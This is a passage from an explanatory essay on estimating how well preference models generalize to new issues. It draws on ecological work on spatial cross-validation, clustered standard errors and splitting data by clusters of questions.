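A block is useful only if it is large enough. Places become less similar with distance, and ecologists call the distance at which the similarity disappears the range. In the landscapes of Roberts and colleagues, the model's errors were correlated up to about 10 cells apart, and blocks had to be substantially larger than that to estimate the true error well.

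The geometry explains much of this. In a 10 by 10 block of test cells surrounded by training data, every cell lies within five cells of the edge, so every test cell has training data within the range. In a 20 by 20 block, some cells near the centre are about 10 cells from any training data, but three quarters of the cells still lie within five cells of the edge. Mahoney and colleagues found that the best settings separated the centre of the test area from the training data by 25% to 41% of the grid's width, while the outcome's range averaged about 25% of the width.

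Overfitting is another reason to use large blocks. If a model has fitted some of the dependence through its predictors, its errors will look less related than the underlying data are, and the measured range of dependence will be too short. Roberts and colleagues found signs of this when they predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America. The model's errors were almost unrelated beyond about 220 km, but its AUC kept falling as the distance between training and test areas grew well past that. Differences in climate between the areas had too little influence to explain the fall. The researchers suspect that competition, disease and local adaptation vary by region, and that the model had partly learned these regional patterns through the climate data.

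They therefore advise measuring the range in the raw data rather than in the errors, and treating it as the minimum block size. Current practice is to check several block sizes. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) sets the block size from the measured range, then repeats the test with blocks of 200 km and 600 km.

A developer of preference models could apply the same procedure with similarity between questions in place of distance:

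1. Take many pairs of questions that the same people have answered, and calculate the correlation between the answers for each pair.
2. Plot the size of the correlation against the similarity of the questions, measured by embeddings or by expert labels.
3. Find the similarity below which the correlations are no larger than chance would produce.
4. Form groups wide enough that most questions in different groups fall below that level.

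Answers on food taxes may correlate with answers on smoking bans, alcohol sales and gambling, because all of them involve paternalism. If a developer held out food taxes but trained on the other three, the held-out block would be about as wide as the range of the correlation, or narrower, and the score would still overstate the accuracy a ministry could expect on questions about railways. Edges are probably a bigger problem for questions than for landscapes, because questions differ in more than two ways. Three quarters of the cells in the 20-by-20 block lie close to an edge, but in a five-dimensional block with the same proportions, 97% would.

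### Tracked elk and new people

Roberts and colleagues also tested the effect of grouping by individual, using satellite tracking data from 43 female elk in Alberta. They compared the places each animal used with random points in its home range, and fitted a model that predicted use from features of the environment. They measured the model's success by the rank correlation between its scores and how often the elk used places with those scores.

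With random folds, each fold contained a fifth of every elk's recorded positions, and the model appeared to perform extremely well. When the researchers instead kept all of an elk's positions in one fold, the correlation was clearly lower on average and varied much more from fold to fold. The model already included a separate baseline for each elk, the standard statistical treatment of grouped data, but random folds still gave an optimistic result.

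The researchers then also required elk in different folds to have home ranges that did not overlap, and the correlation fell no further. Elk that shared ground apparently behaved no more alike than any other two elk, so keeping each animal in one fold was enough. Nobody knows the true error for real elk, so this study is weaker evidence than the simulations about which score is correct. But it offers a practical way to look for the right group size, which is to enlarge the groups until the score stops falling. For preference data, a developer could hold out single questions, then issues, then families of issues such as all health regulation. The score may never level off, however, as the Douglas fir example suggests.

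*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* makes a similar comparison with people instead of elk. It reports that accuracy dropped by almost three points for labelers outside the training groups. This drop is small, perhaps because all the labelers worked from the same detailed instructions.

### Choosing the wrong model

Developers also use test scores to choose between models, and a random split can lead them to the wrong one. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass varied with latitude along a simple three-parameter curve. Closely related species had similar random deviations from the curve. The researchers fitted eight equations of increasing complexity and used several methods to choose among them, repeating the whole procedure 100 times.

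Random cross-validation picked the equation with the right structure in only 12% to 18% of runs, and usually chose one that was too complex. Picking one of the eight equations at random would have been right 12.5% of the time. Folds that kept related species together did much better. A regression that accounted for the family tree also did much better, leading to the right structure in 60% of runs, but it still underestimated the error.

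The 50-issue example shows how this could happen with preference models. Suppose one model has learned a general rule that is right 65% of the time on any issue, and another has memorized the popular side of each issue. They score 65% and 80% on a random split, so the developer keeps the model that memorized, which is right 50% of the time on new issues. The same bias affects decisions about how long to train and how large a model to use, whenever the validation set contains the same issues as the training set. Testing the final model on new issues would reveal its poor accuracy, but by then the developer would have discarded the better one.

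### Error bars when judgments come in groups

Grouping also makes test results less precise than they look. Suppose a developer holds out 10 whole issues with 100 comparisons on each, and the model is right on 70% of the 1,000 comparisons. The usual standard error for a proportion is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but a model that misjudges the public mood on railways will get many of the railway comparisons wrong.

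Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite it in their work on a test of cultural values in language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of test comparisons per issue. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in right and wrong predictions that comes from differences between issues. It is 0 if the model is equally accurate on every issue, and 1 if it gets each issue entirely right or entirely wrong. The variance of the average score is the usual formula's value multiplied by the design effect.

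If ρ is 0.2, the design effect in the example is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 1,000 comparisons then carry as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error rises to 6.6 points and the interval widens to about ±13 points, so the model's accuracy on new issues could be from 57% to 83%.

More comparisons on the same issues would hardly help. As m grows, the information from one issue approaches that of 1/ρ independent comparisons, which is five when ρ is 0.2. Even a million comparisons on these 10 issues would leave an interval of ±12.7 points. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports the same limit for language models that repeatedly rated the same items. The repeated ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of an item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

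#### How large the correlation might be

A ρ of 0.2 is fairly high, since it implies that accuracy varies between issues with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, ρ would be about 0.05 and the interval about ±7, still more than twice the ±3 that the usual formula gives. The memorizing model in the 50-issue example is right either 80% or 20% of the time on each new issue, so its ρ is 0.36, and a test on 10 issues would have an interval of about ±19 points. If it happened to guess the popular side on eight of the ten issues, it would score 68%.

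In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of grouping on tests of Anthropic's language models, using clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence within groups directly from the data. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large as the usual ones on DROP, which has many questions about each of 588 passages; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages; and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. If the groups within each test were of equal size, these ratios would correspond to a ρ of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Questions about one passage differ from comparisons on one issue, but these figures make 0.2 a reasonable assumption until someone measures ρ for the data in hand.

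In one case, grouping made almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Allowing for dependence between votes on the same prompt increased the errors by less than 0.1% for 99% of chatbot pairs, because visitors rarely submit the same prompt twice. When m is close to 1, the design effect is close to 1 whatever the value of ρ. However, thousands of different prompts could still fall into a few dozen issues, and grouping by prompt would not detect dependence within those issues.

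#### Which interval applies

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that whether to use the wide interval, which comes from clustered standard errors, depends on whether the population of interest includes groups that are missing from the sample. For example, the clustered errors are correct if the researcher has drawn 100 groups from a population of 1,000. If the sample covers every group in the population, the usual standard errors can be correct even when the clustered ones are much larger.

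A margin of ±3 is therefore about right for further comparisons on the same 10 issues, but a claim about new issues needs ±13. A random split with the usual formula can get both the score and its precision wrong. In the 50-issue example, a developer with 1,000 test comparisons would report 80% accuracy, ±2.5 points, for a model that is right half the time on new issues.

#### How many issues a test needs

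The design effect also shows how to allocate a fixed budget. The table gives the number of issues needed for an interval of ±5 points, assuming accuracy is 70% and ρ is 0.2.

| Comparisons per issue | Issues needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 10 | 91 | 910 |
| 20 | 78 | 1,560 |
| 100 | 68 | 6,800 |

Going from 10 to 100 comparisons per issue makes labeling more than seven times as expensive and reduces the number of issues needed by only 23. A developer who can find new issues cheaply should collect many of them, with perhaps 10 or 20 comparisons on each.

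When a test covers only a handful of issues, the developer must also estimate the variation between issues from very few numbers. The simplest method is to calculate the accuracy on each issue and treat the 10 results as the data. This also prevents issues with many comparisons from dominating the average. Lambert describes a similar practice in training, where developers average the loss within each prompt. With 10 results, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 rather than 1.96, which widens the interval in the example from ±13 to ±15 points.

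Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 groups. They note that with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with a known true accuracy. The clustered intervals contained it too rarely. Only a Bayesian method that lets each group's accuracy vary around an overall average produced intervals that contained it as often as they should at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same model the method assumes. When the researchers varied those assumptions, it generally still did no worse than the standard intervals.

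Many preference datasets contain fewer than 50 issues. The dataset from Agarwal and colleagues has 41 question groups. If a developer held out each group once, training a new model each time, the interval would shrink from the ±13 points of a 10-issue test to about ±6, under the same assumptions. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because the models would share most of their training data.

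A developer needs fewer held-out issues to compare two models than to measure either model's accuracy, provided both models are tested on the same issues. Some issues are hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other on each issue. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. If each model's score has a standard error of 6.6 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.9 across issues, the interval for the difference is about ±6 points. With ten issues, the developer could detect that one model is 10 points better than another, but would still be quite unsure how accurate either would be on the railways.

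## Matching the split to the intended use

Holding out whole issues estimates a model's accuracy on new issues, but most users will also ask about issues that the training data cover, so the estimate may be too low for them. Ecologists have the same problem with maps, which include places both near the data and far from it, and they disagree about how to test the maps.

### One forest model, two scores

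In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) examined maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground. Two widely used maps of tropical forests had good test scores but showed opposite patterns in central Africa. The researchers suspected that random splits had inflated the scores.

They tested this with records from logging concessions in five countries, where foresters had measured 11.8 million trees. They averaged the records over one-kilometre squares and kept 28,225 squares after removing those with unreliable data. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 variables. Nine were satellite measurements of reflected light, and the rest described climate, terrain and soil.

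Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart. The researchers therefore grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. The table compares the results with those from random folds and from a null model that always predicted the training average. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.

| Test | R² | Root-mean-square error (tonnes per hectare) |
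|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Held-out clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Null model | – | 82 |

The model seemed to explain about half of the variation in biomass when tested on random folds, but it was barely better than predicting the training average when tested on held-out clusters.

The researchers also tested the model on single squares after deleting all training data within a set radius of each square. R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. They used only test squares whose climate and reflectance stayed within the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions probably don't explain the drop in R².

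A second model, trained only on the squares' geographic coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The 36 variables could also predict a square's coordinates with an error of about 25 km. The first model had apparently used climate and reflectance as a proxy for location, and then predicted a biomass similar to that of neighbouring squares. Ploton and colleagues ran the same check on the data behind a published global map of soil worms. The published model had an R² of 0.86 on random folds, and a model with only coordinates reached 0.80.

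Developers of preference models could borrow this check by training a baseline that receives only the issue and the side each statement takes. If the baseline matched the full model on a random split, the full model's score would be no evidence that it had learned anything beyond which side is popular.

### The case against spatial blocks

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected this way of testing maps. Their argument has four premises:

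1. The accuracy of a map is its average error over every cell in the mapped area.
2. A probability sample, in which every cell has a known and non-zero chance of selection, gives an unbiased estimate of that average.
3. The random selection makes the sample valid even if neighbouring cells are alike, so test cells may lie next to training cells.
4. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only on cells far from its training data, although much of the map may lie close to the data. It can also remove whole climates from training, which forces the model to extrapolate.

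They conclude that spatial cross-validation estimates the wrong quantity and usually makes maps look worse than they are. The third premise is compatible with the warnings about dependent data. Opinion polls follow the same logic, since a pollster who draws voters at random doesn't have to discard those who live next door to each other.

To test the argument, Wadoux's team treated an existing biomass map as the truth for a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole rectangle. They trained random forests on samples of 500 cells and compared the real error with several estimates of it, repeating this 500 times for each way of choosing the training cells.

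| How the error was estimated | Training cells spread over the area | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Too low |
| Spatial folds | Too high | Too high |
| Single cells, no training data within 350 km | Much too high | Much too high |

The geometry explains the last row. With 500 training cells scattered at random over this rectangle, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. The single-cell test used distances of at least 350 km, more than ten times the distance needed for the map.

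The experiment supports Wadoux and colleagues for maps of well-sampled regions, but it doesn't justify the random-fold score in central Africa. Ploton's squares lay in dense clusters with wide gaps between them, and random folds were too optimistic for clustered data in Wadoux's experiment. Ploton and colleagues accept that their model explained more than half of the variation close to the sampled forests. The model's accuracy over a whole map therefore depends on how much of the map lies in the gaps.

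Spatial splits did better in the simulations by Mahoney and colleagues because the goal was to estimate error on other landscapes, far from any training data. The researchers say their results may not apply to estimating a map's accuracy.

### New groups and new conditions

Roberts and colleagues distinguish two ways a test case can be far from the training data. It can come from a new group, such as another valley, which may have a familiar climate but its own diseases or history. It can also have new predictor values, such as temperatures above any in the training data, which require extrapolation even within a familiar valley. A split can hold out either, both or neither, and each choice estimates a different error. The table restates their scheme with examples for a model trained on questions about food taxes and smoking.

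| | Groups divided at random | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar predictor values on both sides** | Known group, familiar conditions: another junk-food tax question | New group, familiar conditions: late-night alcohol sales |
| **A range of predictor values held out** | Known group, new conditions: a food tax that would hurt farm animals | New group, new conditions: elephants in zoos |

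Developers can easily hold out more than they intended. If the zoo question is the only one in the data that involves animal welfare, holding it out removes animal welfare from training. The resulting score would underestimate the model's performance for a user whose new issues involve only health, cost and freedom. Roberts and colleagues advise using blocks no larger than necessary and assigning them to folds so that each fold contains a similar range of conditions.

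The opposite mistake is to hold out conditions and assume the groups are new too. In the Douglas fir study, blocks defined only by climate lowered accuracy much less than large geographic blocks did, because two nearby places can fall into different climate blocks. Similarly, a developer who held out every question that mentions religious freedom would still train on other questions about the same issues.

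### Weights for clustered data

A year later, in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), Wadoux's team proposed keeping random folds but weighting each error by the inverse of the local sampling density. If one region has ten times as many data points per square kilometre as another, each error in the denser region counts a tenth as much.

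They compared the methods on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 training points in five arrangements. When the points were spread evenly or at random, error estimates from ordinary random folds were within 10% of the true error in nearly all cases. Weighting reduced the bias for clustered points, but substantial bias remained when the clustering was strong.

The fifth arrangement copied the layout of Ploton's forest data, enlarged to fit Europe, and left most of the map without nearby points. Here the weighted estimates were far too optimistic, and spatial blocks came closest to the truth, though they were still biased. This result, from a team that had argued against spatial blocks altogether, is good evidence that Ploton and colleagues were right to distrust random folds for a map with large gaps.

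### Matching the distances

A more direct solution is to test the model at the distances over which it will have to predict. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, give a procedure called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching:

1. Measure the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point. The distribution of these distances is the target.
2. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training data. If these distances are not significantly shorter than the target, use random folds and stop.
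3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by location. Repeat this with many different numbers of clusters, from a few large ones to one for each point.
4. Each time, merge the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds where possible.
5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every test point to the nearest point outside its fold.
6. Keep the folds whose distances best match the target.

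To compare two distributions, the program plots a curve for each, showing the share of points within each distance, and calculates the area between the curves. This area, the Wasserstein statistic W, is zero for a perfect match.

Linnenbrink's team tested the procedure on an artificial species in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training points in five arrangements. The matched folds gave reasonably accurate estimates for all five. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and spatial folds usually overestimated the error. W also helped predict how wrong an estimate would be, explaining at least 60% of the variation. In a second simulation covering Europe, W explained only 28%, and the matched folds were too optimistic for strongly clustered data. Geographic distance is evidently only part of what makes a prediction difficult.

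The procedure also cannot match the target if the map covers places farther from the data than any two training clusters are from each other, because no set of folds can reproduce those distances. If nobody knows where the model will be used, there is no target to match.

### Where the score applies

No split can test a model on conditions that appear nowhere in the data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, therefore propose marking the area of applicability, the part of a map where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They put all predictors on the same scale and weight each by its importance to the model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index for each new place:

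dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

These are distances between predictor values, so two places on different continents can be close. If the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, the index is 1.07.

Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off using the cross-validation folds. They calculate the same index for every training point, using the nearest point outside its fold, and take the 95th percentile. Places with a higher index lie outside the area. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the area was on average almost identical to the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was considerably higher.

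Because of this cut-off, the choice of folds affects the area as well as the score. Random folds leave close neighbours in training, so the cut-off is low and the area small. A high score from random folds can therefore be correct, but only for places very similar to the training data. One similar training point may be weak support for a prediction, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also describes a measure that counts the training points within the cut-off.

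In May 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, a group at the University of Münster, brought these ideas together in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. They treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum, with most maps somewhere between them. They reran Wadoux's Amazon experiment with four arrangements of the training data: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one being mapped.

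Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three arrangements. For the fourth, the separate region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including spatial blocks, though the estimates improved when the researchers counted only predictions within the area of applicability. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample guarantees an unbiased estimate. This seems to settle most of the dispute, since each side was right about a different part of the continuum. But using a preference model on entirely unfamiliar questions is like the fourth arrangement, where no form of cross-validation worked well.

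### A mixture of known and new issues

Suppose several ministries use the same preference model, and 60% of their questions concern issues in its training data. The model is 80% accurate on known issues and 62% accurate on new ones. Its expected accuracy over all the questions is:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 62% = 72.8%

A random split would give 80% and a split by issue 62%, so neither alone gives the right figure. Expected accuracy is not very sensitive to the mixture. It would be 74.6% if the share of new issues were 30% instead of 40%, and 71% if the share were 50%. The accuracy on new issues may be a larger source of uncertainty. If the developer knows it only to within 13 points, it adds about 5 points of uncertainty to expected accuracy.

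The same calculation works when the test set's mix of questions differs from the intended use. If 900 of 1,000 test questions concern known issues, the plain average is 78.2%. The developer can correct this by weighting each question by its category's share of the intended use divided by the category's share of the test set. The weights are 0.67 for known issues and 4 for new ones, and the weighted average is again 72.8%.

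*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) extends this approach to several properties at once, such as distance and climate. It weights the test set to match the intended use on each property separately, which requires less data than matching every combination. In the paper's simulations, weighting removed most or all of the bias, provided the test set covered the kinds of predictions the model would have to make. Weighting can't correct a test set that contains no issues new to the preference model.

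The mixture also affects which model to choose. If 40% of the questions concern new issues, the memorizing model from the earlier example (80% on known issues, 50% on new ones) would be right 68% of the time, so it is a better choice than the model that is right 65% of the time on every issue. The second model is better only if more than half of the questions concern new issues, so a developer who always chose models by accuracy on held-out issues would sometimes choose the worse one.

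Distance matching replaces the two categories with a continuous scale. A developer would take a sample of the ministries' questions and measure the distance from each to the nearest training question, using embeddings or expert labels. They would then group the training questions more and more broadly, from single questions to families of issues, and keep the grouping that best reproduced those distances. The distances should be between questions rather than comparisons, because ten comparisons on the same question would otherwise count as ten close neighbours.

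With enough data, separate accuracies with weights are probably more useful than a single matched score, because users with a different mixture of questions can recalculate the total. A user with only one question doesn't need the total. The transport ministry's railway question is new, so the relevant figure is 62% rather than 72.8%.

### When future questions are unknown

A company that publishes a preference model for anyone to use has no sample of future questions. It can still report how accuracy changes with distance from the training data, so that users can look up the accuracy to expect for their own questions. Ploton and colleagues did this for their forest model. They measured how R² fell with distance and used the result to map the expected R² in each square.

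The table shows what such a report could look like for the imaginary model, with the new issues divided into two bands.

| Nearest training question | Accuracy | Share of the ministries' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same issue | 80% | 60% |
| Related issue | 66% | 24% |
| No related issue | 56% | 16% |

The two lower bands still average 62%, but if the training data contain nothing on public ownership or transport, the railway question belongs in the last band, where the model's expected accuracy is only 56%. The curve also shows where to stop using the model. Roberts and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable accuracy and finding the distance at which the model falls below it, which they call the forecast horizon. A ministry that required 65% accuracy would use this model for related issues but not for unrelated ones.

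The simplest way to estimate the curve is to group the test questions by their distance from the training data. But the distant questions may also be unusual in other ways, such as being more technical or having answers people are less sure of. Ploton's method avoids this problem by testing the same places at every distance and changing only which training data are deleted. For preference data, the developer would test the model on the same questions each time, first after training with similar questions included, then after retraining without questions on the same issue, and then after retraining without questions on related issues either. Deleting data also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison would include models trained with the same number of unrelated questions deleted at random.

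This takes a lot of compute because every deletion requires training a new model. Ploton and colleagues ran their random forest 16,000 times, which would be infeasible with a large language model. With three distances and ten groups of test questions, a developer would need to train 30 models, or 60 with the random deletions. That may be feasible for a small preference model.

An area of applicability would take less work, since the developer can calculate it from the folds already used. Preference models don't usually come with a list of predictors and their importance, but the distance could be measured between the model's internal states. Meyer and Pebesma mention a similar proposal for neural networks but don't pursue it because it doesn't work for other kinds of model, a limitation that doesn't matter here. However, if a model doesn't represent a difference between two questions, its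 internal states for them will also be similar. A railway question could then fall inside the area because the model didn't represent what was new about it. Measuring the distance with an independent embedding would be a useful check.

### Where the analogy with space fails

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two value questions, whereas ecologists agree on the distance between two forests in kilometres even if they disagree about how far apart the forests have to be. Two embedding models can rank the same questions differently by distance, and each ranking would lead to different matched folds and a different score. Developers can test a distance measure by checking whether accuracy falls steadily as distance grows. If it doesn't, matching on that measure won't make the test more realistic.

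A forest's location is separate from its climate, so ecologists can distinguish a new group from new conditions by comparing two places 1,000 km apart that have the same climate. The text of a value question determines both the issue and the considerations involved, which makes the two much harder to separate. An expert panel can help by labeling the issue and the considerations independently, but the division then depends on the panel's judgment.

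Wadoux's criticism of spatial blocks also depends on the map having edges, which let a researcher see how much of the map lies close to the data. The questions people might ask have no such boundary. New technologies and laws create issues that no earlier dataset could have included, and a developer can't say what share of all possible questions a dataset covers. The area of applicability does provide a boundary, but it is drawn around the training data rather than the intended use.

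The most serious difference is that a map-maker can number every cell and pick 500 at random, but nobody has a complete list of value questions to draw a probability sample from. Every cell also has a biomass, whether or not anyone has measured it, while people may have no settled view on a question until somebody asks them.

If the model is already in use, part of the list may exist. A company could draw 400 questions at random from last year's requests. For each question, it could show the candidate answers to a randomly chosen person from the relevant public and compare that person's choice with the model's prediction. At an accuracy of about 73%, the margin of error would be roughly ±4 points. By Wadoux's argument, the estimate would be unbiased for last year's requests no matter how many of them resembled the training data, and the company wouldn't need to define an issue or measure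 a distance.

This is probably the best test available for a model that receives a steady stream of similar questions. It is less suitable for a reward model used in reinforcement learning, because training changes the answers the model has to score, and a sample from the start of training may not represent those at the end. Last year's requests also will not include a question that a ministry asks for the first time, such as the one on railways, so for that the developer has to rely on issues held out from the existing data.

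## Holding out whole clusters of issues

To hold out whole issues, a developer must first decide which questions belong to which issue. Few preference datasets include that information, and sorting thousands of questions by hand is slow. Instead, an algorithm can cluster similar questions, and the developer can then put each cluster entirely in either the training set or the held-out set.

### From questions to clusters

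Bakker's team prepared its political questions in this way. The first five steps below follow Bakker and colleagues, who did not take the sixth:

1. Delete stock phrases. The team removed strings such as "should we" and "the UK", so that questions would not look similar merely because they begin alike.
2. Compute an embedding of each question. The team used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which returns a list of 512 numbers.
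3. Group the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each question to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats the last two operations until the groups settle.
4. Repeat this for many values of k, and choose one.
5. Move whole clusters to the test set, one at a time and at random, until it is large enough. The team stopped once it had at least 300 questions.
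6. Set aside some of the remaining clusters as a validation set.

To choose k, the team used the silhouette score. For each question, let a be the average distance to the other questions in its cluster, and b the average distance to the questions in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the question clearly belongs to its cluster, and a score near 0 means it lies on a boundary between clusters. The team tried every number of clusters from 5 to 300 in steps of five, starting the algorithm from 100 random positions each time, and averaged the score over all questions. According to the paper's appendix, the score levelled off at 125 clusters, but the number in the main text is 110.

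When the score levels off, many values of k fit about equally well, but the choice still affects the test. If every question were its own cluster, holding out clusters would amount to a random split of the questions. With only five clusters, each would combine many issues, and holding out one would remove a fifth of the data.

### Balancing the two sides

Clusters differ in size, so choosing them at random can make the test set larger than planned or give it an unusual mix of answers. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) describes two ways to control this in hate-speech detection, where a model labels posts as hateful or harmless. Both methods put 10% of the posts in the test set and keep the share of each label the same in the training and test sets. If the shares differed, a lower score could reflect the different mix of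 labels.

Their first method, Subset-Sum-Split, looks for clusters that together contain the number of posts the test set needs from each class. Suppose the test set needs 30 hateful and 70 harmless posts. A cluster with 20 hateful and 30 harmless posts could form the test set together with one that has 10 hateful and 40 harmless posts. The program tries every number of clusters from 3 to 50 and keeps the closest match, preferring fewer clusters. If no combination fits exactly, it adds posts from another cluster, chosen at random. The test clusters may lie anywhere in the data.

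Closest-Split instead gathers the test set in one region, as far as possible from the training data. It starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds neighbouring clusters as long as they fit. It then fills the remaining places with the individual posts closest to the test clusters. Both methods can therefore divide a cluster at the last step, so a few test posts may closely resemble posts in the training set.

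Cross-validation is more demanding, because every fold has to be balanced. Wecker and colleagues (2020) adapted k-means to account for cluster size and label distribution. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) includes this algorithm in a free library of 31 splitting methods. Evening out the clusters can separate similar questions, though. Ordinary k-means puts every question in the nearest cluster, but an algorithm with a strict size limit sometimes has to use one farther away. If 60 questions concern smoking and a cluster can hold 40, the other 20 end up elsewhere, possibly on the other side of the split.

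For comparisons, the developer can balance the labels by randomizing the order of the two statements, since which one counts as A is arbitrary. But some issues may be less contested than others, and these one-sided issues are easier to predict. The developer should check that one-sided comparisons are about as common in the test clusters as in the training clusters, and draw a new selection of clusters if they are not.

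### How far scores fall

Larson and Shah measured the effect of cluster splits on five text-classification tasks. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from a general-purpose language model. Its accuracy was between 87% and 98% on random splits, and fell by 4.5 to 13.4 points when they held out whole clusters. As a control, they divided every cluster proportionally between training and test, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Keeping the clusters apart must therefore have caused the drop. Two larger neural networks that sorted 400,000 scanned documents were 94.9% and 90.6% accurate on random splits, and lost 14.9 and 24.3 points on a cluster split.

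Scores dropped much further in tests on hate speech. Züfle and colleagues tested four language models on 22,317 Reddit comments. They report the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. All four models scored about 82% on random splits. Subset-Sum-Split lowered the scores significantly, but how much depended heavily on the clustering algorithm's starting point. With Closest-Split, most scores fell to between 0% and 25%. On a second dataset, whose posts are hateful, offensive or normal, scores of 60% to 66% fell by about 36 points, to the level of guessing or below.

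A cluster split of political questions would probably cause much smaller drops in performance, because Züfle and colleagues grouped posts by how a model processed them, not by subject. They trained the model to detect hate speech and then clustered its internal states. In one of their splits, the test region lay between the hateful and the harmless posts, where classification is hardest. Clustering the states of models without this training did not produce such difficult splits. They warn that their splits probably underestimate real-world performance, and recommend them only for research. A developer who wants a fair estimate for new issues should therefore compute the embeddings with a general-purpose model, not the preference model under test.

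Their experiments also show why the validation set needs its own clusters. For most of the Closest-Splits, validation accuracy was about five points higher than for random splits, even though the models then failed on the test set. A developer who relied on validation accuracy would not have seen the failure coming. With 50 clusters, a developer might train on 34, use 8 to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, and test on the remaining 8.

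Bakker's team instead split its tuning data by question, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, so it used questions on known topics to decide when to stop training. This doesn't inflate the score on the held-out topics, which played no part in that decision. If anything, it could have lowered the score, since further training may keep improving results on known topics after it starts to hurt them on new ones.

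### Political questions on unseen topics

Bakker's team held out 302 questions from 14 topics and trained on 2,320 questions from the other topics. It also held out 300 questions from the training topics, so performance on new questions can be compared between familiar and new topics.

In one experiment, groups of four people wrote their opinions on a question, and the system produced three statements meant to win the group's agreement. The participants then rated these statements and one another's anonymous opinions. The table shows how often they preferred the system's statements, with 95% intervals in brackets.

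| Comparison | Known topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average human opinion | 78% (75–80%) | 76% (74–79%) |
| Best statement against best human opinion | 65% (61–69%) | 59.5% (56–63%) |

The two-point drop in the first row could easily be due to chance. The 5.5-point drop in the second row has an interval of roughly 0 to 11 points, and the true uncertainty is wider because the new questions cover only 14 topics. If that drop is real, the system's lead over the best human opinion shrank by more than a third, from 15 points above the 50% expected in an even contest to 9.5. Bakker and colleagues conclude that their model generalizes "without apparent loss of performance", which seems slightly generous.

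#### What the reward model contributed

These win rates describe the whole system. A large language model that writes good statements could beat human opinions even if the reward model chose badly among them. Another of the team's experiments measured the reward model's contribution by comparing the full system, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 statements, with the same language model writing a single statement. Selection raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on known topics and about 30% on new ones. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reward model was less useful on new topics.

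That result is encouraging, but the task was easier than the ministry's because the reward model received each person's written opinion on the new question. If someone has written that trains would be cheaper under public ownership, the model only has to recognize that a statement in favour of re-nationalising the railways agrees with this. The opinion reveals most of the issue effect in the earlier formula, so a model gains little by memorizing that effect from other comparisons on the same issue.

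The team's other results fit this explanation. Participants whose opinions the system had not used when writing a statement agreed with it less than those whose opinions it had used, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. The reward model also outperformed six simple rules, such as choosing the statement that shares the most words with the opinion, so it did more than match words, but good reading comprehension might still explain its performance. A ministry that wants to predict reactions before asking anyone has no opinions to give the model, and this experiment cannot show how well the model would do without them.

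#### How new the topics were

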